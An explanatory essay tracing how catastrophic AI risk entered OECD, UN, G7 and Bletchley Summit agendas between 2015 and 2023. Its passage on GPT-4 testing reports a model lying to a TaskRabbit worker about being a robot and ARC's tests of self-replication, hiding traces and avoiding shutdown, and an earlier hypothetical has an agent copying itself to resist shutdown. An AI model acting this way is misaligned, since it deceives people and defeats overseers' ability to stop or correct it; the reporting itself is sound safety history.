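# How catastrophic AI risk entered international governance in 2023

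## Catastrophic risk, frontier AI and the bodies that set the international agenda

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence, through deliberate use or by accident, causes mass deaths or the breakdown of systems that societies depend on. Researchers had argued about it for years before 2023, but governments mostly discussed other things in their meetings on AI. Within a few months in 2023, the subject reached heads of government, the UN Security Council, the G7 group of rich democracies and a summit that Britain convened on it.

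International statements on AI risk changed between 2019 and 2023. In May 2019 the ministers of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In its preamble they warned that AI might affect societies and economies unevenly, and listed concerns including "transitions in the labour market, inequalities, and implications for democracy and human rights", competition between firms, personal data and the security of computer systems. On 1 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union wrote of the most advanced AI models that "there is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", in the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

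Governments' concerns in 2019 and 2023 overlapped. The ministers of 2019 also wanted AI systems that, in the OECD's words, "do not pose unreasonable safety risk", even under foreseeable misuse, and the signatories at Bletchley called fairness, privacy and bias "critically important". The bigger change was in where governments thought the harm would come from. In 2019 they defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives", which suggests that trouble starts with a badly chosen application. In 2023 they located the danger in the models' general capabilities, which they admitted nobody fully understood. A week after Bletchley, the OECD's governing Council rewrote its definition so that an AI system's objectives may be "explicit or implicit".

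### What officials meant by AI risk

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, sorted the harms into three groups in the UK Government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023): social harms such as bias and misinformation, misuse by "bad actors", and losing control of AI altogether. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had spoken of malfunctioning systems in July at the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023). Accidents should be a separate category because they are unintended, unlike misuse, and most do not involve losing control of AI.

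Bias and disinformation are present harms. A hiring program is biased, for example, if it marks women down because its developers trained it on a firm's past appointments. American regulators and legislators were worrying about deepfakes, including fake sexual images of real people, well before 2023 (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). It was never quite settled whether such harms belong under "safety". British MPs asked Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, about this (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). He answered that bias was a safety risk, though he thought AI had exacerbated many of these harms rather than created them.

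Misuse means that someone sets out to do harm with an AI system's help. The standard example, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave the Security Council, is that a system that helps people understand biology may also help them make a biological weapon. Researchers have since used foundation models to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's commentary on the evidence review of the same name by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) and over 100 other experts. The review belongs to a series commissioned by the governments at Bletchley. It is much less clear how far such abilities raise the danger in practice. Clifford told the MPs that he considered the risk from the models of November 2023 relatively low. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*,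 a law firm's summary of the 2026 review, still reports substantial uncertainty, because anyone who wants such a weapon faces practical barriers that a chatbot does not remove.

AI can cause harm that nobody intended. Inside Privacy's summary lists misleading medical advice and flawed code among the failures, along with the worry that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, leave people less chance to step in before the damage is done. One patient following a chatbot's misleading advice about a medicine is not a catastrophe, but the same fault in software that runs many hospitals or power stations at once might be.

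Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. For example, an agent told to keep a service running might copy itself to another machine when engineers try to shut it down. In 2023 officials reasoned mainly from scenarios like this. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the Security Council that nobody had given a future superintelligence any practical reason to protect humankind, and that finding one might take decades. Clifford described a more gradual version, in which societies hand over more and more of their economic and social processes to AI systems. Loss of control differs from an ordinary accident in that people can no longer intervene, but the border is blurred, and the 2026 review lists loss of control under malfunctions, next to unreliability.

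Officials and campaigners used three words with different meanings for the worst outcomes. A "catastrophic" event takes a heavy toll, but survivors may rebuild. "Extinction" means that nobody survives. "Existential" is broader than extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term in 2002, applies it in *Existential Risk* to the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" and to the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. The term therefore covers some events that people would survive, as IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* points out. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* gives the example of a global totalitarian regime that never ends. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be catastrophic, but not existential if civilisation recovered.

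Word choice mattered in diplomacy. In a one-sentence public statement of May 2023, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) quotes, leading AI scientists and executives wrote of "the risk of extinction from AI". Guterres spoke of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". The governments at Bletchley used "catastrophic" but not "extinction" or "existential", so a state could sign without taking a view on whether AI might cause human extinction. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister made the distinction explicit at the Security Council, accepting that AI could lead to catastrophic outcomes but calling for a treaty only if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged.

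### Why the newest models caused the alarm

Most AI systems before the late 2010s did one job, such as recognising faces or recommending films. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on very broad data, typically a good part of the text on the internet, and then adapt to many jobs. A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of a text. A program measures the error in its predictions and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to make the error slightly smaller. After trillions of repetitions, the developer has a base model, which can be specialised through a second, cheaper round of training called fine-tuning. The same technique works for biology and cooking, the examples Clifford gave the committee.

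Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. A common rule of thumb puts it at six times the number of parameters times the number of text fragments. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion fragments of training text would need about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. More compute pays for a larger model, for more text, or for both, and researchers had found before 2023 that the prediction error then falls along a smooth curve, roughly

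error ≈ E + a · C^(−b)

where C is compute, E is a floor that no amount of training removes, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. Because b is small, each further improvement costs several times more than the last. It has still been worth buying, since a model that predicts text better has usually picked up more of what lies behind the text: grammar first, then facts, some arithmetic, working computer code. This is a regularity and not a law of nature.

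The curve forecasts a model's average performance over all kinds of text, so developers could be confident that a new model would be better without knowing what it would be able to do. Instructions for breaking into a computer network make up a tiny share of that text, so a model could become good at them while the average barely moved. Developers also do not write such skills into the model, so a colleague reviewing the code would not notice them. Clark compared the industry to people "building engines without understanding the science of combustion", and added that users keep finding uses that developers had not anticipated.

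Rising investment made this urgent. Clifford told the committee that GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and that he expected the models of 2024 to receive 10 to 100 times as much investment. He said more investment would make models more capable, but neither governments nor their developers could predict which capabilities would emerge, "particularly in specific domains". If that is right, a government that waits for proof of a dangerous ability will get it only after the model exists, and perhaps after the public has access to it. Much of the case for testing models before release rests on this argument.

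What counts as "frontier AI", the official term for these models, changes over time for the same reason. At Bletchley, governments applied the term to highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and to narrow systems with comparably harmful abilities. Compute is a convenient way to guess which models qualify, though it is less reliable than it was in 2023. The 2026 review, as quoted in the legal blog post *AI Safety* (2026), attributes a growing share of progress to techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

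### Who can do what, and who decides the agenda

The Security Council is the only one of these bodies that can bind states that object, because all UN members agree under the United Nations Charter to carry out its decisions. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. If the Council determines that a threat to the peace exists, it may order sanctions or, where those would fail, use force. These decisions need nine votes, and any permanent member can veto them. Governments proposed nothing close to these powers for AI in 2023. Holding a debate is much easier, because it is a procedural decision, which needs any nine votes and can't be vetoed.

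Under the UN Security Council's 1946 rules, the Secretary-General drew up the provisional agenda and the Council's president approved it. Most items now come from informal agreement among the members, who adopt a calendar of work at the start of each presidency, as Sievers and Daws (2019) explain in *Which of the Council's Rules of Procedure have been implicitly modified*. The presidency rotates monthly, and the president commonly circulates a concept note some days before a meeting on a broad theme. A government that wants to raise a new theme therefore has to wait for its month as president and persuade the other members not to object. Britain held the presidency in July 2023 and circulated its note on AI four days before the debate.

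Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly can discuss and recommend almost anything, but its recommendations do not oblige states to act. It does control the UN's budget and can set up subsidiary bodies by resolution, so it could create a scientific panel on AI without a treaty. To create an organisation with inspectors and legal rights over states, like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), governments would instead have to negotiate and ratify a founding statute. According to United Nations guidance, to add an item to the Assembly's agenda, a state sends a letter with an explanatory memorandum, and a steering group called the General Committee makes a recommendation.

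The Secretary-General is the UN's chief administrative officer. He can bring any matter he thinks threatens peace to the Security Council, appoint advisers, publish proposals and make speeches that newspapers report, but he cannot create an agency. When Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI in July 2023, he could not set one up himself, but he could convene an advisory board on his own authority.

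The G7 has no charter, permanent staff or legal powers. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States take turns presiding for a year, and the EU also participates. Japan presided in 2023. The presiding government largely chooses the themes, and officials then negotiate a text that every leader can accept. The group has influence on AI because most of the leading developers outside China have their headquarters in its member countries.

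The OECD works through committees. It can adopt Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, but for AI it chose a Recommendation, which is a political commitment and not legally binding. According to its own chronology, the OECD held a forum on AI in 2016 and a conference in 2017. In May 2018 its digital policy committee agreed to form an expert group, whose more than 50 members met four times. The committee approved a draft in March 2019, and ministers adopted it in May. This slow process produces a text that many governments will support, but it is badly suited to a subject that became urgent over a single winter.

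A government that does not want to wait can call its own summit. The host picks the date, the guests and the subject without needing a committee's approval. It can also hold separate meetings for different guests. Clifford said that the British had decided early to include China in the general discussions and to keep a separate session for "like-minded" countries. But a one-off summit has no powers or staff, and nothing follows from it unless the participants agree to continue.

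These routes explain how an item reaches the agenda, but not why it does so at a particular time. The American political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation in 1984, which Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, describe as three streams that run more or less independently. In the problem stream, attention shifts abruptly between issues, and policymakers notice only a tiny fraction of them. In the policy stream, specialists slowly revise proposals until their colleagues find them acceptable. The politics stream concerns whether those in power have a motive and an opportunity to act. Policy changes markedly only when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political interest coincide, which they do only briefly. Because attention moves faster than anyone can design a policy, the people who succeed have often had their proposal ready for years and were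 looking for a problem to attach it to. Kingdon called them policy entrepreneurs and likened them to "surfers waiting for the big wave".

Kingdon studied health and transport policy in Washington, but international bodies, unlike Congress, have several agendas with different gatekeepers, so a proposal that stalls in one may succeed in another. Scholars have begun to extend his framework to international organisations, above all the European Union, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis note in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. The three also report a common complaint that researchers apply the framework loosely and define its terms as they please. The complaint has force, because a sympathetic researcher can make almost any success look like three streams meeting. The framework is more useful when evidence could contradict it. For example, if governments in 2023 took up ideas that nobody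 had prepared, that would fit better with the rival account by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in which a surge of attention can bring radical change without long preparation.

It also helps explain why an earlier proposal for a global AI summit did not succeed at the time. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee proposed that Britain host one in London by the end of 2019. The summit was meant to address the ethical use of AI, and the same committee judged the real risks "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. No such summit took place by then. Ritchie and colleagues point out that the idea was realised only in 2023, at Bletchley Park.

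## 2015–2022: why catastrophic risk stayed off intergovernmental agendas

Most governments shared the Lords committee's view that the real risks of AI were mundane. Between 2019 and 2021 they negotiated four prominent international texts on AI, none of which was meant to address mass deaths or machines that nobody can stop. A few people at the UN and inside the British government did raise such outcomes during those years. What happened to their attempts is probably the best evidence of why the subject stayed off the agenda.

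### What governments agreed before 2023

The OECD's principles came first, in May 2019, and the G20 and the Global Partnership on AI both built on them. Besides referring to "unreasonable safety risk", the OECD ministers asked developers and operators to keep records of datasets and decisions so that others could later work out why a system acted as it did. They also wanted safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", but listed them under human-centred values and fairness. In the OECD's terms, an operator could decide to retire a system at any point while it was running, but the ministers did not consider that a system might obstruct that decision.

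In May 2024, the OECD governments added a clause to their 2019 AI Principles saying that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The addition suggests that they did not think the 2019 text already dealt with this problem.

A general duty of safety can fairly be read as covering catastrophes, but it gives officials no reason to look for one particular danger. The preamble suggests that the ministers had market competition in mind. They hoped to make trustworthiness a "competitive parameter in the global marketplace", so that firms with safer products would win more customers. Such competition does little to prevent a disaster whose victims are mostly not the firm's customers.

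The G20 (2019), a forum of large economies that includes China, Russia and India, adopted the OECD's principles in June 2019 at its trade and digital economy ministers' first joint meeting, in Tsukuba, Japan. The ministers listed challenges including changes in the labour market, privacy, security, ethical issues, new digital divides and the need to build skills. They gave as much space to start-ups and helping small firms afford AI as to these challenges. They were also careful about what they endorsed. In the annex, the G20 "supports" the principles for people who build and use AI, but only "takes note" of the recommendations on national policy.

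A year later, 14 countries and the European Union founded the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) to bring experts from governments, companies and universities together on practical projects. In the *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the founders chose four subjects for its working groups: responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. They also asked the experts to study how AI could help countries respond to COVID-19. Although the pandemic had just shown how badly prepared governments were for a catastrophe, the founders treated AI only as a way to help respond to one.

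UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, came closest to addressing human control of AI. Its member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) in November 2021, without the United States, which had left the organisation at the end of 2018. They wrote that "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems", and that people should have the final say where a decision is hard to reverse. People might choose to cede control "in limited contexts", but that choice remained a human one. These provisions assume that people hand over control on purpose and can therefore decide to keep it, so they leave out the case in which people want control back and cannot get it.

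In one passage, UNESCO's members looked further ahead and said that AI might in the long term challenge humans' "special sense of experience and agency". That passage is about how people will understand themselves, not whether they will survive. Among the recommendation's values, the word "existential" describes humanity's need for a healthy environment. The members also limited themselves to ethical issues within UNESCO's mandate, with particular attention to education, science, culture and communication.

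From 2014, governments met in Geneva to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. Their long debates about human control concerned a commander's control over a particular use of force. In 2019 they agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The talks did not cover a general-purpose model in a company's data centre, however dangerous, because it was not a weapon.

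### The exceptions and what followed them

On 7 October 2015 two academics spoke about existential risk at UN headquarters in New York: Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had come out the year before, and Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. They spoke at a side event, a meeting that a state organises alongside the General Assembly without adding anything to the Assembly's agenda. Georgia hosted it with UNICRI, the UN's institute for research on crime and justice, and its main subject was national plans against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. According to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, the two men led the part of the meeting on AI.

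Nick Bostrom told diplomats at a UN meeting that human activity threatened humanity's future over the next century far more than natural disasters did. He added that most of the plausible threats would come from technologies that people could already anticipate, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015). Gizmodo reported that the speakers also discussed artificial superintelligence, meaning AI whose abilities greatly exceed those of humans. The audience included 130 participants from more than 65 countries, according to UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015). But the organisers' summary doesn't mention superintelligence or extinction. The organisers were concerned that terrorists might use autonomous machines to deliver dangerous materials.

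UNICRI, which had launched an AI programme in early 2015, continued to work on AI after the event, but as a crime research institute it narrowed the subject to crime. Irakli Beridze, a senior adviser at the institute, gave a talk in The Hague in November 2016. One slide in Beridze (2016), *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics at the United Nations*, is headed "An Existential Risk?", while others show drones over French nuclear plants and AI that helps small farmers find markets. The institute opened a permanent centre in The Hague in September 2017. UNICRI's *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* describes the centre's work as crime prevention, criminal justice and the rule of law, with projects on deepfakes, facial recognition and online child abuse. In July 2018 the centre met with INTERPOL in Singapore to discuss how robots and AI could help the police, according to the UN Innovation Network's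 *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics for Law Enforcement*.

In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 24 September 2019, Boris Johnson, Britain's new prime minister, spoke mostly about technology and asked whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". Ritchie and colleagues interpret it as a return to the most extreme risks, and UN News' *UK's Johnson warns of dystopian digital future* (2019) summarised the speech's main theme as AI "run amok".

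The full text hardly supports either reading. In Johnson (2019), *PM speech to the UN General Assembly*, the terminators get one line, alongside limbless chickens from synthetic biology and tiny robots that replicate inside human cells. Johnson spent far longer on surveillance, including household devices that record their owners' habits, governments that censor messages as people type them, and algorithms that refuse a mortgage without appeal. He said that people had controlled earlier inventions and might not control digital ones, but he was talking about who holds the data. He then rejected "anti-scientific pessimism" altogether. The speech drew "laughs and baffled looks from delegates", according to the news agency report in Dawn, *Limbless chickens, killer robots* (2019).

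Johnson also invited the delegates to a summit in London the following year to agree on global principles for new technology. It took place a year late, on 29 and 30 November 2021, as the Future Tech Forum. The UK Government's *Future Tech Forum opening keynote* presented it as the summit Johnson had announced at the UN. The hosts no longer mentioned terminators. They asked how technology would change over the next five to ten years and how countries could use it against global challenges. In the UK Government's *Future Tech Forum* (2021), they gave online harms as their example of what goes wrong without good governance.

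The same UK government had declared in its *National AI Strategy* of September 2021, two months before the forum, that it "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. Artificial general intelligence means a system that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do, and it is non-aligned if it pursues goals its makers did not intend. The strategy cites *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book about this problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, so the government had evidently looked at the research. It also told officials to coordinate an assessment of long-term AI safety across government and to work with the security services and leading researchers on how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks".

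None of this appeared in the strategy's section on foreign policy, where ministers promised to promote human rights and the rule of law, work on technical standards and oppose the use of AI for repression. The government's interest also faded at home, at least in public. In July 2022 a government paper on regulation, quoted by Ritchie and colleagues, advised regulators to attend to "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". Regulators who followed this advice would have had little reason to spend time on non-aligned general AI.

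The UN had two more chances to take up catastrophic AI risk in 2021. One came in May, when China, which was presiding over the Security Council, held an informal meeting on what emerging technologies mean for peace and security. It used the Arria formula, under which members meet outside the Council's official proceedings and take no decisions. AI was one of several technologies covered. The Council adopted nothing afterwards and held no formal meeting on AI until July 2023.

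In September 2021 António Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, his plan for the future of international cooperation. He wanted governments to define extreme, catastrophic and existential risks better, and proposed that the UN report on global risks every five years. He also suggested a Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that might include regulating AI in line with shared values. He presented the compact separately from his proposals on global risks, and treated AI mainly as a digital issue. The long consultations on the compact had barely begun by the end of 2022.

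### What AI researchers believed

In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, Vold and Harris (2021) trace the idea that machines might take over to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 and to Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control. Academics wrote little about it until the 2010s, when AI began to improve quickly. Stephen Hawking said in 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and OpenAI's founders set up the company in 2015 with the stated aim of building general AI that benefits everyone.

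Warnings from a physicist and from entrepreneurs do not show what ordinary AI researchers thought. In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts, a small research group in California, surveyed about 4,300 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. One question asked them to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of AI that outperforms humans at every task, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", such as human extinction. The median respondent gave the worst outcome a 5% probability. Almost half gave it 10% or more, and a quarter gave it zero.

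AI Impacts put more direct questions to smaller groups. When it asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, the median answer was 5%. When it asked how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcomes, the median was 10%. The second figure should not be higher, since loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause these outcomes. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But if a change of wording can double the median, it is hard to treat either number as a measurement.

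Critics also pointed out that the 10% figure, which campaigners often quoted in 2023, came from only 162 people. Researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to fill in a long questionnaire about its future, and AI Impacts had close ties to organisations that were already worried. Writing machine learning papers also doesn't make someone good at forecasting events that have never happened.

These are good reasons not to treat 5% as the probability of extinction, but they matter less to what governments could have known. Even if everyone who ignored the survey invitation thought the danger negligible, a sizeable group of active, mainstream researchers did not. Governments could also have learned this earlier, because a similar survey in 2016, two years before the OECD convened its experts, had produced the same median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome.

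### Testing the explanations

Scholars and officials have offered several explanations for governments' silence. A good explanation has to fit what happened when somebody did raise the subject, and it can't rest on a condition that was still present in 2023, when governments changed course.

Disagreement among researchers does not explain why governments acted in 2023 and not earlier. The survey shows that researchers were divided in 2022, and they were just as publicly divided a year later, when governments signed the Bletchley Declaration. At most, the disagreement gave officials an excuse to wait, and it did not stop the British government from taking non-aligned AI seriously in 2021.

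Fear of losing a technology race has a similar weakness as an explanation, because the rivalry had not eased by 2023. In 2021 a commission set up by the US Congress and led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the former deputy defence secretary Robert Work did warn that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". As Ritchie and colleagues recount, the commissioners wanted lawmakers to be cautious about regulation and to consider export controls against China. But rivalry didn't keep China from calling the informal Council meeting that year, and Britain expressed its worry about general AI in the same strategy in which it planned to become an AI superpower. Rivalry better explains why governments kept all four texts non-binding, since a state that fears falling behind has good reason to refuse limits on its own developers but much less reason to refuse to talk.

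Narrow mandates explain much of why catastrophic AI risk stayed off intergovernmental agendas after 2015. They determined how some bodies treated the subject once it reached them, but they did not keep it out everywhere. Bostrom and Tegmark found an audience through a crime research institute, which went on studying crime. UNESCO's members wrote about ethics and culture, and the diplomats in Geneva wrote about weapons. Other bodies had room to discuss catastrophic risk. GPAI's founders wrote their own mandate, the G20 can discuss whatever its members like, and nobody ruled Johnson out of order when he spoke about terminators in the General Assembly. The Security Council later debated AI under the same Charter as before.

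Another explanation is that specialists in ethics held the advisory posts and steered governments towards bias and privacy. This fits UNESCO well, because its members drew on a 2019 study by the organisation's commission on the ethics of science and technology. It fits the OECD less well, because the 50 or so experts there came from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and the technical community as well as universities, and they reported to a committee on the digital economy. Trade ministers also attended the Tsukuba meeting. Economic officials are at least as likely as ethicists to have shaped these texts, and one would expect them to write about growth, jobs and consumer trust. Still, advisers tend to bring up what they already work on. This may be why the British strategy mentioned alignment, since its drafters had read the literature on it.

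There is more direct evidence that officials thought of the danger as science fiction. The Lords committee said almost as much, and the delegates laughed at Johnson, though he had rather invited the laughter. The label also covered much more than superintelligence. UNICRI complained in *Centre on Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* that even preparing against the misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists remained a fringe issue, "confined to the realms of science fiction". The British strategy fits this explanation less well, because officials wrote openly in it about non-aligned AI. Still, less than a year later, calling such risks "hypothetical" was enough to set them aside. People stop calling something science fiction once they have seen it work, so this explanation is hard to separate from the next one.

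The remaining explanation, that no system had yet made the danger visible, fits the record best. When Bostrom spoke in 2015, the most impressive AI systems recognised images and played video games, so diplomats had no existing system against which to check his warning. This also explains why the exceptions led to no further action, without assuming that anyone suppressed them. Officials moved on to deepfakes, online harms and facial recognition, which they could already see.

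In mid-2020, the year before the British AI strategy came out, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write passable essays and simple computer code. It impressed specialists, but access was through a programming interface with a waiting list, so few ministers probably tried it. People in power had no such system that they had used themselves until the end of 2022. This helps explain why catastrophic risk stayed off intergovernmental agendas, though the explanation may owe something to hindsight, since the subject took off only once and several other things changed at about the same time.

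The people who raised catastrophic AI risk also asked governments to do little about it, so visibility isn't the whole explanation. Bostrom and Tegmark came to brief delegates, and Johnson wanted principles for technology in general. The British strategy called for domestic assessments, and Guterres's risk report was to cover every kind of global danger. No body received a proposal specifically about catastrophic AI risk that it could adopt or reject. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream contained almost nothing at the intergovernmental level, so even a sympathetic minister would have had little to put forward. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, heads of government could see what the newest models did, but they still had no agreed idea of what to do about them.

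## November 2022 to April 2023: ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the call for a pause

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use for free, at the end of November 2022. The bank UBS estimated from web-traffic data that about 100 million people used it in January (Hu, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, 2023), and its analysts could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster. *How popular is ChatGPT?* (Korzekwa, 2023) concluded that the phone game Pokémon GO had probably grown faster, though ChatGPT's growth was still an outlier. Ministers, their advisers and many of their voters had tried ChatGPT by the spring.

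### What officials could see for themselves

After ChatGPT's release, officials could form a view of advanced AI without a briefing, by typing a question in plain English. The same program could draft a speech or fix a spreadsheet formula. Ritchie and colleagues call the release a watershed, partly because a program this broad, unlike the single-purpose systems before it, raised the possibility of a technology as widely useful as electricity.

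The range of tasks a chatbot could do also made it much harder to decide who should oversee it. A medical regulator can oversee software that reads X-rays, but the same chatbot can give medical advice, draft contracts and do homework.

But using ChatGPT did not make people think of mass deaths. Hu named student cheating and misinformation as the worries of the time. In February 2023 a Microsoft chatbot told a journalist to leave his wife, a sign that developers did not fully control their products. For evidence of more serious dangers, officials had to rely on tests that ordinary users could not run.

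### What testers found in GPT-4

OpenAI published such tests in March 2023 with its next model, GPT-4. The *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the model's risks and the company's safeguards, draws on the work of more than 50 outside experts who spent months trying to make the model misbehave. Many of the alarming examples come from an early version with few safeguards. OpenAI trained the released version to refuse many of the same requests.

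Some of the experts tested whether GPT-4 could help someone make nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. They put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, sometimes by several hours, without making it less accurate. It could also rework some publicly known biochemical compounds, including harmful ones, but the testers could not get it to design new compounds. Its longer answers were often vague or wrong. OpenAI said that an attacker would also need materials and laboratory equipment. The testers did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to use the model this way.

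The cybersecurity results were similar. GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code and write convincing phishing emails if it had background on the target, but it was poor at turning the flaws into working attacks. A chemistry test was perhaps more worrying. A tester connected the model to other software, including a literature search and a tool for planning chemical syntheses. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, this combination found similar chemicals that were for sale. The tester ordered one, and it arrived at the tester's home even though the supplier had asked for a university or laboratory address.

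OpenAI also asked the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, to test for a risk closer to loss of control. ARC examined whether GPT-4 could replicate autonomously, that is, spread and sustain itself without human help. Its researchers placed the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. They then tested whether this program, running on a cloud server with a small amount of money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing a language model on a new server and hiding its traces.

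In one task, the model had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, by hiring a worker through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. When prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should invent an excuse. It told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

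Overall, ARC found GPT-4 "ineffective" at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding being shut down. This offered limited reassurance, because ARC could not fine-tune the model for the task and never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to repeat the work on the final version, with its own fine-tuning, before anyone could judge reliably, but released GPT-4 anyway. AI agents now carry out long tasks on their own, so ARC's result is not a reliable description of today's systems.

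OpenAI had also looked into delay. It worried that GPT-4 would push competitors to hurry and cut corners, and said this was one reason it had spent six months on safety work before the launch. It asked forecasters with good track records what would reduce this rush, and they predicted that waiting another six months or launching with less publicity would help.

### The call for a six-month pause

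About a week after the launch, the Future of Life Institute also asked for a delay of at least six months, but it wanted developers to stop training and not just postpone a release. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange the pause quickly.

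The institute's main reason for seeking a pause was that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators could not understand, predict or reliably control. It asked whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda, automate away all jobs, or one day outnumber and replace humans, and whether they should "risk loss of control of our civilization". It argued that unelected technology executives should not make such decisions. OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to have independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit the growth of compute. The institute argued that this point had come.

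During the pause, developers and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute cited the OECD principles of 2019, which include a clause on "unreasonable safety risk", as legal precedent for this standard. The principles are weak support for it, because they are not binding and requiring that a product pose no unreasonable risk is much less demanding than requiring proof of safety beyond reasonable doubt. The institute was more convincing when it pointed out that societies had held back from other technologies, such as human cloning.

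The letter also called on governments to introduce new regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, audits, liability for harm and public funding for safety research. A separate paper with policy recommendations followed on 12 April. The earlier warnings at the UN had included almost no such proposals.

Fortune (2023) counted over 1,100 signatories on 29 March, and by August 2026 there were 31,810. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak got most of the headlines, but the scientists probably mattered more to a government deciding whether to take the matter seriously. They included Stuart Russell, whose book the British AI strategy had cited, and Yoshua Bengio, founder of the Quebec AI institute Mila. Mila announced his support in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Ian Hogarth, a British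 technology investor who would soon work for Sunak, also signed.

PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the early names included forged signatures of Xi Jinping and of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and that the institute then began to verify new ones. It also named the Musk Foundation as the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, with about €3.5 million. Since Musk had helped to found OpenAI and left on bad terms, some people suspected the letter was an attempt to slow a rival. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, denied this in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* and said Musk had no part in drafting the letter.

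### Objections and replies

Some of the sharpest critics were researchers whose work the institute had cited. The letter's first reference was "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four responded with a joint statement on 31 March. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed them (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). Mitchell told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

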